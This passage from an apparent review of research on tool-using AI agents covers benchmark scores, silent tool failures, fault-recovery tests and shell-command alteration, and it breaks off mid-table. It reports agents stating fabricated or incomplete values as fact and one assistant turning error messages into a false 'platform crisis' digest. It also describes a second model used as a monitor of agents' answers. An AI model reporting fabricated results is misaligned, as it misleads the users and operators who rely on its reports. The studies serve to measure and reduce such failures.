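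The 4B model could write valid tool calls but gave up after one or two failed attempts. All its runs ended before any contract applied and were labelled "other". The 9B model kept going, switching to a different program when a request failed, waiting through scheduled maintenance and slowing down after hitting a rate limit. Wang and colleagues conclude that the larger model has gained mid-task restraint, though "persistence" seems at least as good a word for some of this behaviour. The 27B model waited through maintenance every time but never passed the rate-limit task.

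We therefore can't tell from the 0% score whether the 4B model can copy a token or meet a deadline. All-or-nothing scoring can also make a gradual improvement look like a jump, because errors compound over a long task. If a task has ten independent steps, raising the success rate per step from 60% to 95% raises the success rate for the whole task from 0.6% to about 60%.

The jump between the 4B and 9B models may also be due to how they were served. The full results list the 4B model as running on the researchers' own machine with vLLM, a program for serving models, and the 9B model as running on the hosting service Hugging Face, though other parts of the paper list both as running locally. The older Qwen 2.5 family shows a similar jump. Its instruction-trained models scored 0% from 1.5B to 32B, all on a service called Featherless, and 23.2% at 72B, on Hugging Face. No model listed under vLLM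 or Featherless passed any episode. Many of these models would have failed anywhere, and the 4B model made valid tool calls, which is evidence against a simple fault in the set-up. Still, researchers should run the 4B and 9B models on the same server before attributing the jump to model size.

Other families improved more smoothly:

| Family | Scores, from smaller to larger models |
|---|---|
| Ministral 3 | 6.1% (3B), 19.2% (8B), 28.3% (14B) |
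| Gemma 4 | 7.1% (E2B), 17.2% (E4B), 38.4% (26B), 37.4% (31B) |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0% (1.5B to 32B), 23.2% (72B) |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0% (4B), 56.6% (9B), 64.6% (27B), 70.7% (397B) |

Wang and colleagues describe Qwen 2.5's scores as climbing gradually with size, but only one of the four sizes had a non-zero score. The results do support their broader point that no particular size makes a model good at these tasks. Qwen3.5-9B scored eight times as high as Llama-3.3-70B, which has nearly eight times as many parameters. At least across families, a model's training evidently matters more than its size.

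### Base models and instruct models

Developers build a language model in two stages. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, hold a conversation and use tools, and the result is often called an instruct model.

Every base model in the study scored 0%, from Qwen 2.5 1.5B to Qwen 2.5 72B. Several of the matching instruct models scored much higher, including Qwen3.5-9B (56.6%) and Ministral-3-14B (28.3%). Wang and colleagues call this their cleanest evidence that models learn to follow contracts during post-training.

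The comparison doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The paper's appendix explains that base models lack the format for tool calls, so they produced loose text and never sent the server a meaningful request. They would have scored 0% on any benchmark that requires tools, with or without contracts. Models clearly need post-training to attempt the tasks, but the result doesn't show whether post-training teaches the care with deadlines and exact text that the benchmark is meant to measure. Post-training alone isn't enough to succeed, since the instruct versions of Qwen3.5-4B and of Qwen 2.5 up to 32B also scored 0%.

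The study would have tested base models more fairly if it had included a few worked examples of tool calls in the prompt, or had asked the models to copy a long token.

### Why did GPT-5.1 do worse than GPT-5?

GPT-5 scored 70.7%, GPT-5.1 scored 48.5%, and GPT-5.2 scored 74.7%. The drop from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 is probably not due to chance. GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on 12 tasks and better on three. If either model were equally likely to do better on each of those tasks, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time.

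More than half of the loss came from five tasks that GPT-5 passed on every attempt and GPT-5.1 never passed. Four of them involve long tokens, very long addresses, addresses in scattered pieces and signed download links. In the fifth, the agent has to resist a shortcut. GPT-5.2 passed all five on every attempt.

Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to post-training because, they say, the three models share one pretrained base. They argue that post-training weakened specific habits, such as waiting, copying exactly and refusing a forbidden step, and that it mainly damaged integrity. In the abstract they also blame sycophancy, a model's tendency to please its user, but they did not measure it in any of their experiments.

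The data only weakly support the claim about integrity. GPT-5.1's pass rate fell by 33 percentage points on the integrity tasks, 25 on the timing tasks and 20 on the mixed tasks. The drops on the integrity and timing tasks represent only five and three episodes, so one episode more or less would noticeably change the comparison. Of GPT-5.1's 51 failures, 21 were labelled as wrong values and only 4 as altered text. A wrong value can result from a copying error, but also from a wrong calculation or a misread instruction.

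The evidence for a shared base is thin too. Wang and colleagues cite OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), but that announcement doesn't mention the base of earlier models. The Next Web, a technology news site, reported at the launch of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI had not trained a completely new base since GPT-4.5. That would fit a shared base for the models in between, but the report gives no source.

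A bigger problem is that the three models may have run under different settings. These models can reason before they answer, and developers choose how much effort they spend on it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (2025) gives "none" as the default for GPT-5.1. According to Microsoft's developer documentation page *ReasoningEffort type*, all models before GPT-5.1 default to medium effort.

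| Model | Score | Default reasoning effort | Knowledge cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | Medium | September 2024 |
| GPT-5.1 | 48.5% | None | September 2024 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.7% | None | August 2025 |

Wang and colleagues report a temperature of 0 for every model but don't report the reasoning effort. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 accept a temperature setting only when reasoning is off, and GPT-5 returns an error for any request that includes one, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*. GPT-5 has a full set of scores, so the researchers' software must have dropped the setting for at least that model. If they left the reasoning effort at its default, they compared GPT-5 with reasoning on to GPT-5.1 with it off.

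This would explain the fall without any loss of ability. OpenAI found no comparable drop on Tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents that use tools, when it set reasoning effort to high for both models. GPT-5.1 scored 67.0% to GPT-5's 62.6% on airline tasks, 77.9% to 81.1% on retail, and 95.6% to 96.7% on telecom. But Tau2-bench doesn't check for exact copying, so its scores can't rule out a decline in that skill.

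GPT-5.2 scored higher than GPT-5 even though its default is also no reasoning. This could still fit the explanation if GPT-5.2 needs less reasoning to do the same work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that, with reasoning off, GPT-5.2 is much better at using tools than GPT-5.1.

Other results from the same announcement suggest a real difference between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The MRCRv2 test requires a model to reproduce one earlier response from a long conversation full of similar ones. On the shortest conversations, of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the average match with the original text was 98.2% for GPT-5.2 and 65.3% for GPT-5.1, both with maximum reasoning. This task is similar to the long-token tasks, so GPT-5.1 may well be worse than GPT-5.2 at copying regardless of its settings. Without a figure for GPT-5, though, the results don't show that GPT-5.1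 lost an ability GPT-5 had.

GPT-5.2 may also differ from the others in more than post-training. OpenAI's model documentation pages *GPT-5* and *GPT-5.1* both list a knowledge cutoff of 30 September 2024, while *GPT-5.2* lists 31 August 2025. OpenAI must have trained GPT-5.2 on eleven months of newer material, possibly by extending the pretraining.

GPT-5.1 scored much lower than GPT-5 in the study, but the cause is unknown. The difference in reasoning settings is at least as plausible an explanation as the newer model being worse at preserving tool outputs. Running both models at the same reasoning effort would be a cheap way to find out, since the whole evaluation cost about $200 in model fees. Whatever the cause, a developer who moves an agent to a newer model and keeps the default settings can end up with an agent that handles tokens and deadlines worse.

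### Do hints help on a second attempt?

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the failure labels could help an agent correct itself. They had GPT-5.1 retry 42 of the tasks it had failed under three conditions: with no hint, with the correct failure label as a hint, and with the label of a quite different failure.

| First failure | Cases | Passed with no hint | Passed with the right label | Passed with a wrong label |
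|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | 19 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Missing field | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Expired artifact | 9 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Rate limit exceeded | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Other labels | 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 42 | 6 | 8 | 5 |

They conclude that the content of the hint made the difference, since the agent retried in both cases, but their evidence is a gap of 7.1 percentage points between the right and the wrong label, which is only three episodes. The same 42 failures went through both conditions, so only the cases in which one label worked and the other didn't are informative. On the reading most favourable to the hints, there were five such cases, and the right label worked in four of them. If the choice of label made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur 37.5% of the time.

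The wrong label may also have misled the model, which would make the correct label look more helpful than it is. Most developers would want to know whether a correct label beats a plain retry, and here it raised the number of successes from six to eight. Even with the correct label, 34 of the 42 attempts failed again.

With expired artifacts, the model passed two of nine cases whether or not it was given the right label. Wang and colleagues suggest that telling the agent it was too late gives it nothing useful to do next. This makes sense, because an agent that sent a wrong value can look up the right one, but one that missed a deadline has to reorder its work. To do that, it needs to know how long the artifact lasts and how much time has passed, which the label doesn't include. The scoring program does record such details. In one sample record, an artifact with a lifetime of 15 seconds reached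 the server 42.3 seconds into the task, 27.3 seconds after it had expired. A hint with those numbers might work better than the label alone, but the experiment didn't include one.

In the only rate-limit case, the agent passed when given the wrong label and failed when given the right one. Wang and colleagues think that telling the agent about the limit encouraged it to retry even more aggressively, but one case can't establish that. The evidence for a difference between timing and integrity failures is also weak, because the right label rescued only one more of the 19 wrong-value cases than a plain retry did.

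For timing errors, Wang and colleagues prefer to change the software around the model. They recommend giving lifetimes in a machine-readable form and having the harness enforce the waiting time between retries. For integrity, they suggest that the harness store long values and give the model a short name for each, so that the model never has to copy 8,192 bytes. These proposals are sensible responses to the failures, but the study didn't test them.

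### Newer models

Newer models have since succeeded the leading models in this comparison, so these scores do not describe the best models of late 2026. OpenAI's documentation describes GPT-5.2 as a previous model and recommends GPT-5.6. The *ContractBench* entry in Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI evaluations, links to code that anyone can use to run the benchmark on newer models, but it lists no scores.

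MRCRv2 offers some indirect evidence about copying. On conversations of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, OpenAI reported an average match of 97.3% for GPT-5.4 and 98.1% for GPT-5.5, which is about the same as GPT-5.2 and better than GPT-5.1's poor result. On conversations of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, the average match rose from 77.0% for GPT-5.2 to 87.5% for GPT-5.5. Newer models are therefore probably better at carrying a long value through a long task. However, an average match gives credit for partly correct copies, and a signed address with even one wrong character is useless. MRCRv2 also doesn't test deadlines.

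## What happens when a tool returns a plausible wrong result?

An agent that copies every value exactly also copies a tool's mistakes. When `quote_refund` reads an old copy of the order, its quote is €10 too high, but the call returns no error and the result fits the schema. The outcome depends largely on whether the agent can tell from the result that something is wrong.

### How a tool breaks its contract without an error

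| What is wrong | Example | Can the agent tell from the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible value | A price of −$50 | Yes |
| Contradiction | A count of 10 next to an empty list | Yes |
| Wrong subject | Weather for Tokyo when the agent asked about Beijing | Yes, if the result names the city |
| Stored error page | "HTTP Error 400" in place of a summary | Yes |
| Missing field | No organism listed for a biological model | It can see the gap, but not that the value exists elsewhere |
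| Missing rows | The first 1,000 of 10,000 records | Only if the result also gives the total |
| Outdated value | Last week's price | Only if the result carries a date |

The negative price, the contradictory count and the Tokyo weather are faults that Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) planted on purpose for a benchmark in *When Tools Fail*. Missing fields and rows also occur without anyone planting them. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) audits agents' access to 15 biological databases through ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools. An agent reaches each database through two layers: the database's own programming interface (API), and a wrapper, a small program that presents the API as a tool.

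A language model first read the documentation and listed suspected faults. An agent then ran queries that should expose them, and two authors checked 198 test cases by hand. They confirmed 91 silent failures, 52 in the API and 25 in the wrapper. Missing data or fields were the most common problem, with 38 occurrences. For example, one API returned an empty organism field for a metabolic model, although the database's website showed the organism. The wrapper for ClinVar, a database of genetic variants, dropped the field that shows which submissions count towards a variant's overall classification.

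The agent itself caused few of the confirmed failures. In one of these, it received a correct score from a database of DNA-binding sites but treated it as a general confidence score. The score is −10 × log₁₀(Q), where Q is a measure of statistical significance, so a score of 50 means Q = 0.00001.

The tests targeted suspected faults, so the 91 failures in 198 cases do not give a general failure rate. But they are good evidence that published services break their contracts in this way, often before the model has seen anything. Singh and colleagues also noticed that the agent generally reported obvious failures, such as a refused login, but often did not mention that a wrapper might have cut the results short.

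### From an error page to a "platform crisis"

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, traced a bad value from its source to the user. Wu runs a personal assistant that has about 40 scheduled jobs and sends its owner regular digests. One nightly job looks for themes in some 290 notes. On one night it went wrong as follows:

1. A malformed character in a note interrupted the program that was writing a request to a language model.
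2. The truncated request reached the next program, which rejected it with error 400, "Bad JSON".
3. A logging function wrote the error to the same output channel as the job's results.
4. The calling script read that channel and stored the error messages in a cache, as though they were findings from the notes.
5. A later model call, with instructions to find themes in the cached findings, wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models.)
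6. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

No such crisis had happened. Anyone who opened the cache before the fifth step could have recognised the error messages. At that step the model turned them into fluent prose, and the digest contained no sign of the fault. Wu calls this behaviour "fail-plausible". The most important part of the fix was to send log messages to a separate channel, which took a single redirection operator.

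This was one of 22 incidents over eight weeks, which Wu sorted by how each error escaped notice:

| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the operating environment | 1 | A watchdog's alarm works on the development machine but not on the Mac that runs the system |
| Wrong assumptions | 4 | A program looks for a file in three wrong places and runs without it for five days |
| Swallowed or diluted errors | 5 | A used-up quota reaches the operator only as "502 Bad Gateway" |
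| Fabrication from polluted context | 4 | The "platform crisis" |
| Skipped steps and blind diagnostics | 8 | A backup fails for 60 days, and the same restriction blocks the diagnostic tools, whose empty output looks normal |

A person reading the system's output discovered about 70% of the failures, while 4,286 unit tests mostly kept passing. Wu included only incidents that the automated checks had missed, so these figures don't measure how useful the tests are overall. Wu also classified the incidents together with Claude, the AI system that helped build the assistant and draft the paper, and no independent person checked the classifications. The individual chains of events are therefore more informative than the percentages.

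### Can agents spot an obvious fault?

The benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, called ToolMaze, tests what agents do when a tool fails partway through a task. It has 270 simulated tools and 400 tasks, divided equally among four workflow shapes:

- **C1, a straight line.** The agent makes five to seven calls, and no tool has a substitute.
- **C2, a substitute.** At least one step has an equivalent, such as a second weather service, or several small tools that together replace a larger one.
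- **C3, alternative routes.** At least one part of the task can go through either of two different sequences of tools.
- **C4, a combination.** The workflow has several such choices and averages 11 calls.

Each task runs once without a fault and once with each of four faults. An explicit fault returns an error message, and an implicit fault returns a well-formed but wrong result. Either can be transient, affecting only the first call, or permanent, affecting every call to that tool. The agent should call the tool again after a transient fault, but if the fault is permanent, it should find another way to do the task or, if there is none, stop and report the problem.

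The table gives the percentage of tasks that eight models completed correctly, rounded to whole numbers. For the last column, the prompt included a warning that tools may fail or return unexpected data, and an instruction to check whether results made sense.

| Model | No fault | Error message once | Error message always | Wrong result once | Wrong result always | Wrong result once, with warning |
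|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77 | 49 | 27 | 6 | 6 | 28 |
| GLM-5.1 | 76 | 60 | 33 | 8 | 9 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71 | 60 | 30 | 7 | 9 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70 | 68 | 35 | 12 | 10 | 26 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 57 | 37 | 23 | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42 | 43 | 16 | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42 | 42 | 19 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 42 | 41 | 17 | 6 | 5 | 8 |

A ninth model, GPT-5.5, completed 70% of tasks when there was no fault. Across the four faults, it completed an average of 31% without the warning and 44% with it.

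Calling the tool again fixes both a single error message and a single wrong result, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 68% of tasks after the error message and only 12% after the wrong result. Its recovery from error messages shows that it could call a tool again, so it must usually have failed to detect that a wrong result required this. In one C4 task, a tool returned a corrupted cryptocurrency price. One model cross-checked the price and requested it again, while another used it in its portfolio calculations without checking it.

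The warning helped the strongest models a great deal, raising Gemini 3.1 Pro from 7% to 43%. Much of the problem is therefore that agents don't look for bad data unless told to. Even with the warning, agents recovered from about 81% of one-off error messages but only 28% of one-off wrong results, averaged over the models.

These faults should have been easy to spot, because Zhu and colleagues instructed the language model that generated them to make every corruption obvious from common sense or basic logic, for example by showing a record as updated before it was created. Neither would reveal a refund quote that is €10 too high, so agents would probably do even worse with errors of that kind, and a general warning would probably help less.

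Some of the low scores may also be due to agents following their instructions. The standard prompt includes an instruction to complete every part of the task and never mentions stopping, even though stopping is the correct response to a permanent fault in a C1 task. With this prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped in only 6% of C1 tasks with a permanent error message, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 9%. With the warning prompt, which explicitly allows the agent to stop, the rates were 21% and 60%.

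Agents did best on C2 tasks. With the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 51% of C2 tasks after a single wrong result but only 8% of C1 tasks, although retrying the tool would have worked in both. One reason may be that ToolMaze corrupts only one tool in each group of substitutes. An agent that calls both weather services gets a correct reading from one of them, even if it doesn't notice that the other is wrong.

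Zhu and colleagues also report that recovery improves more slowly with model size than ordinary task completion does. Among six open models, a tenfold increase in parameters came with gains of 17.9 percentage points on fault-free tasks and 4.9 points in recovery. This is weak evidence about the effect of size, because the models come from several developers who train them differently. Qwen3.6-27B also completed the same share of fault-free tasks (42%) as the far larger Qwen3.5-397B.

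Later studies have reused ToolMaze, including *Outcome Monitors* (2026), which draws on its hardest wrong-result tasks. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports a flaw in the benchmark's harness. When a model wrote several tool calls in one reply, the harness ran only the first but kept the whole reply in the conversation, so the model later treated the skipped calls as if they had run. The published scores may therefore be too low for models that often write several calls at once. The flaw also affected fault-free runs, so it should distort comparisons between faults less than comparisons between models.

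### Why partial data is so dangerous

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested agents with real files, databases and a local web server instead of simulated tools. They gave four agents 30 tasks and injected nine types of fault over 2,100 runs. Each task had a planned way around the fault. They classed each run as correct, as an honest failure if the agent gave no result or said that the data was unavailable, or as a fabrication if the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact.

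| Runs with a fault | Correct | Honest failure | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |
| Partial data, all models | 39.5% | 22.2% | 38.3% |
| Permission denied, all models | 6.6% | 78.1% | 15.3% |
| Database locked, all models | 55.3% | 38.6% | 6.1% |

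In one run with partial data, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them correctly and reported total revenue of 32,000, when the true figure was 48,750. "Fabricated" is a harsh word for this total, since the numbers it added all came from the tool, but the report would still mislead anyone who received it.

The true risk from partial data may be higher than 38.3%. In 84 of the 307 runs where this fault fired, it changed nothing, for instance because the tool had returned only one row. If all the fabrications came from runs where the agent actually received degraded data, the fabrication rate in those runs would be about 56%.

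Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model. Fault type explained 6.1% of the variance in fabrication and the model explained 3.8%, so neither explains much. The finding depends heavily on one fault type, partial data. The other eight faults led to fabrication in 6.1% to 16.4% of runs, a narrower range than the 5.5% to 25.9% among the models. A different selection of models or faults could easily reverse the order.

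A second experiment gives better evidence that what a tool returns when it fails has a large effect on what the agent reports. The researchers kept the task, the tool and the moment of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, 19.8% with a valid but empty result, and 16.0% with a message that the data was unavailable. Within a single model, DeepSeek-V4, the rate was 25% with partial data and zero with the message.

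Agents fabricated less often after many failed attempts than after few, although one might expect the opposite as they run out of steps. When a persistent fault was visible, agents that repeated the failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that repeated it once or not at all. When the data was partial or malformed, in 91% of runs agents repeated the call at most once. Kaynar and colleagues call this "silent ingestion", because the agent accepts the bad data when it first receives it and builds on it.

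Reasoning before each action makes the agent somewhat less likely to fabricate values. Removing that step raised fabrication from 17.3% to 25.6% of runs, although the share of correct answers stayed the same. An instruction never to make up values lowered fabrication to 13.7% overall but didn't help with partial data, where the rate went from 38% to 40%. If the agent treats the rows it received as complete, nothing indicates that the instruction applies.

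### A second model as a monitor

Kaynar and colleagues also added a monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is a stronger model than any of the four agents. Once an error had appeared, it reviewed each further step and could give the agent advice. Before the agent submitted an answer, a series of checks could send it back for one revision:

- **Source.** A program checks whether any of the answer's main values appears in a tool result.
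- **Missing value.** If the answer contains nothing to check, the program asks the agent to restate it.
- **Recalculation.** The program recalculates sums, averages and counts from the rows that the agent retrieved.
- **Relevance.** The monitor model checks whether the answer addresses the original question.

The researchers used programs for most of this because a simpler design had worked badly. In an early version, the model itself judged whether an answer was fabricated, and its 118 vetoes rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones.

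With the full monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% of runs and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Without the relevance check, 54.7% of runs gave correct answers and 13.4% gave fabrications. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained less than the others. Its fabrications fell by 6.9 percentage points, but its correct answers also fell by 5.7 points. The monitor made 6.4 model calls per run on average, while the agent took 11 steps. The study did not test Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, so part of the improvement may come from consulting a better model.

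The monitor helped least with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of those 324 runs it never acted, because no error had appeared. The final checks could detect little either, since the revenue figure of 32,000 matches the rows that the tool returned, and recalculating it from those rows gives the same result. Checking an answer against the tool's output can catch an agent that departs from it, but can't show that the output is incomplete.

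These results depend on language models as judges, so the researchers compared two of them on 216 runs. When the judges had to name the agent's behaviour, such as a retry loop or drifting from the goal, they agreed on 67% of runs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.58. When the judges compared the final answer with the known correct one and classified it as correct, fabricated or an honest failure, they agreed on 94% of runs, with a kappa of 0.91. The study's main results use these simpler, more reliable categories.

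### Agents can also trust a tool too little

In ToolMaze, agents fail when they accept a surprising value. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests the opposite error, in which agents disregard a surprising value that they should use. The benchmark has 1,000 single-turn tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the agent needs a tool that returns a value different from what the model probably remembers, such as an unexpected share price. The other 250 are control questions that the agent should answer without a tool.

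Soni distinguishes four failures. The agent may skip a tool it needs, call the tool but ignore the result, add invented details to the result, or call a tool when none is necessary. A program and two language models labelled each run, and the majority decided. These are the results for eight of the 19 models:

| Model | Used the result correctly | Skipped the tool | Ignored the result | Added invented details | Unnecessary call (control questions) |
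|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.7% | 12.1% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0% | 18.6% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.8% | 17.5% | 4.3% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 77.7% |
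| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 98.4% |

The two Llama models called tools for most control questions, while the other 17 models did so at most 1.6% of the time. Size can't explain the difference, because Llama-3.1-70B scored 8.9% on the control questions and Qwen2.5-72B, which is about the same size, scored 98.0%. An answer counted as correct only if the model had not called a tool, so the low score doesn't mean that Llama's answers were wrong.

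Most models failed ToolFailBench mainly by skipping the tool. Once they had called it, the 17 models outside the Llama family ignored its result no more than about 7% of the time. This fits well with the ToolMaze results, since a model that believes whatever a tool returns scores high when the tool is right and low when it is wrong. Training a model to doubt surprising values might raise its ToolMaze score and lower its ToolFailBench score. Neither benchmark tests whether an agent can tell a right result from a wrong one, which it often can't do without more information, such as a date or a row count.

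Those 17 models ignored results most often in finance, with a median of 12.2% across the models, compared with 0.7% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that remembered prices compete with the returned ones. But part of the gap may be a scoring error, because these figures come from the program alone, which can mistake a rephrased value for an ignored one, and the three raters agreed least in finance.

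### Rejecting a bad value is not the same as recovering

An agent that detects a bad value still has to find the right one or stop. In one C1 task in ToolMaze, a date-conversion tool returned corrupted data on every call. The model that failed the task detected the corruption but called the next tool anyway.

Kaynar and colleagues found a similar gap in their permission-denied runs. Agents reported the problem honestly in 78.1% of them but reached the right answer in only 6.6%, even though every task had a planned alternative. When the researchers let agents repair the file permissions, DeepSeek-V4's correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from zero to 4.2%. Recovery thus depends on both the agent's permissions and its capability.

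Rejecting bad input and recovering from it are both easy to mismeasure. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, which introduced the benchmark AgentProp-Bench, is the study that planted a wrong argument in the first tool call. Its earlier versions put the probability that such an error spreads to the answer at about 0.62 and reported no link between the two abilities. The 2026 revision withdrew both claims. Gemini 2.0 Flash had seemed to reject 95% of the planted errors, but in 165 of 175 runs it had executed no tool, so there was nothing to reject. It often wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same reply, and the harness accepted the answer without running the call.

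No agent in that experiment could have rejected the wrong argument, because the researchers changed it after the model had written the call. As far as the agent could tell, it had asked for the weather in London and received the weather in Manchester, so it could only notice the mismatch and ask again. When the altered call ran without an error, the share of wrong outcomes rose from 26.3% to 71.0%, and 186 of the 277 tasks that had succeeded without the change failed. The researchers selected these runs by whether the altered call produced an error, so the rise is not a clean estimate of the change's effect. It does suggest that the 22-point increase over all runs understates the danger of a wrong value that causes no error.

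Scoring can hide this damage. Over all runs, a panel of three language models put the increase at only 2.5 points because it had no way to check whether values such as temperatures were right. It compared answers with task descriptions, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", that contained no correct values.

*Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) found that, by the sixth call, small models had lost about 70% of the ability they showed with an error-free history, because of their own earlier mistakes. But a fixed answer key can mark sensible calls as wrong after a first error, because the agent may never receive the value needed to match the key's next call. If `find_order` returns the wrong order, for example, the agent cannot work out the right refund, and the key will mark every later call as wrong. The study recommends giving credit for a call that correctly continues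 from the value the agent has.

Retrying is the simplest way to recover, but it works only for some faults. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) recorded agents' tool results and replayed them with 12 types of fault. The best of five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. Automatic retries raised the weakest agent's success rate after timeouts to 100%, from as low as 30%, although retrying a payment could charge someone twice. When the data was outdated, the same agent succeeded in only three or four cases out of ten with every remedy they tried.

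## Can the software between agent and tool change a correct call?

In the refund example, a privacy filter in the harness masks part of a quote number that the agent had copied correctly. ContractBench only simulated alterations of this kind. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for real cases in 47,828 shell commands that coding agents had run for developers on Windows. The software between agent and program changed about one command in forty, often without an error message.

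Such a change breaks what Yang and colleagues call intent-execution correspondence, which holds when the computer executes the action that the agent's call specifies under the tool's contract. "Intent" here means the call itself, not the user's goal, so the correspondence still holds if the refund agent mistakenly enters 4250 in the euro field and the tool pays €4,250. This definition separates the agent's own mistakes from errors introduced between the agent and the tool.

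### Five hops

A shell, such as Bash or PowerShell, is a program that runs typed commands. A shell command passes through five hops between the model and the program that should act on it. At each hop, one side writes the command and the other parses it.

Suppose an agent on Windows wants Node, which runs JavaScript, to print the word "test". It writes `node -e 'console.log("test")'`, which is correct PowerShell.

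| Hop | What happens | What arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool serialization | The harness takes the command out of the model's tool call | `node -e 'console.log("test")'` |
| 2. Host wrapper | The harness hands the command to PowerShell as a single argument | The same text |
| 3. Shell parse | PowerShell works out the program and its arguments | `node` with `-e` and `console.log("test")` |
| 4. Process interface | PowerShell joins the arguments into one line, and Node splits the line again | `-e` and `console.log(test)` |
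| 5. Target parser | Node reads the last argument as JavaScript | An instruction to print a variable named `test` |

No such variable exists, so Node reports an error. The quotes disappear at the fourth hop because Windows PowerShell 5.1 doesn't put backslashes before them. A Windows program receives its arguments as one line of text. When it splits that line, it uses quotation marks to hold words together and keeps a mark as part of the text only if a backslash precedes it (Microsoft, 2010). PowerShell 7.3 preserves embedded quotes and empty arguments, according to Microsoft's *about_Parsing*.

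Losing quotes is one of four ways in which a hop can change a call:

- **Quotes consumed.** A second parser removes quotation marks that belong to the text, as in the Node example.
- **Literals re-expanded.** A program interprets text that it should leave alone. For example, `%PATH%` in an argument to a Windows batch file turns into a list of folders, and an interactive Bash replaces `!x` with an earlier command.
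- **Text truncated.** The older Windows shell `cmd.exe` ends a command at its first line break. Git Bash, a version of Bash for Windows, cuts a quoted argument at 8,186 characters and also merges each pair of backslashes into one.
- **Arguments split or dropped.** A file name with a space arrives as two arguments, or an empty argument vanishes.

Some of these quirks caused problems before agents encountered them. Git's developers had to work around the backslash problem when Git passed Windows paths to a shell, according to a patch note in public-inbox's *mingw* thread.

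### Finding the hop that changed the call

Let a be the intended action, Π the path, and rᵢ the action that the receiver at hop i parses. The first divergence is the earliest hop at which the two differ:

FD(a, Π) = min{i | rᵢ ≠ a}.

In the Node example, the quotes disappear at hop 4. Aider, another coding agent, instead appends the command to the line that launches PowerShell, so the quotes disappear at hop 2 and hop 4 has none left to remove. If a developer fixed only the wrapper, the same command would still fail, because hop 4 would then remove the quotes.

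Yang and colleagues call a change loud if the tool result contains an error flag or a message about parsing or quoting, and silent if it contains neither. The change in the Node example is loud. But if the agent used Node to print `"2"+"2"`, which gives 22, the change would be silent, because Node would receive `2+2` and print 4 without an error.

The researchers needed to find out what a hop received without rerunning the recorded commands, since some might delete files or publish code. They used a witness, which starts the shell as the harness does but reports the text instead of executing it. For Bash, they used the `BASH_ENV` setting, which names a file that Bash runs before the command itself. Their file recorded the command and stopped Bash before the command ran. For PowerShell, they parsed the script without running it, then replaced each program it would have started with a probe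 that listed the arguments it received.

The method then uses the receiver's own parser to check whether the action has changed. Comparing the two texts directly would raise false alarms, because different texts can mean the same thing. In Bash, `"a\b"` and `"a\\b"` are the same word. On 115 pairs of sent and received texts that two people had labelled, the parser-based method matched every label, while string comparison wrongly flagged 15 of the 35 pairs whose action had not changed.

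### How often commands changed on Windows

The commands came from 261 sessions of Claude Code and Codex that six developers at one company recorded over 11 weeks. The researchers focused on "exposed" calls, which contain something a hop might alter. A Bash call counted as exposed if it had a multi-line block of text, a pair of backslashes or at least 1,000 characters. A PowerShell call counted if it passed a program a fixed argument that was empty or contained a double quote, a backslash or white space.

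| Harness and shell | Exposed calls | Changed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
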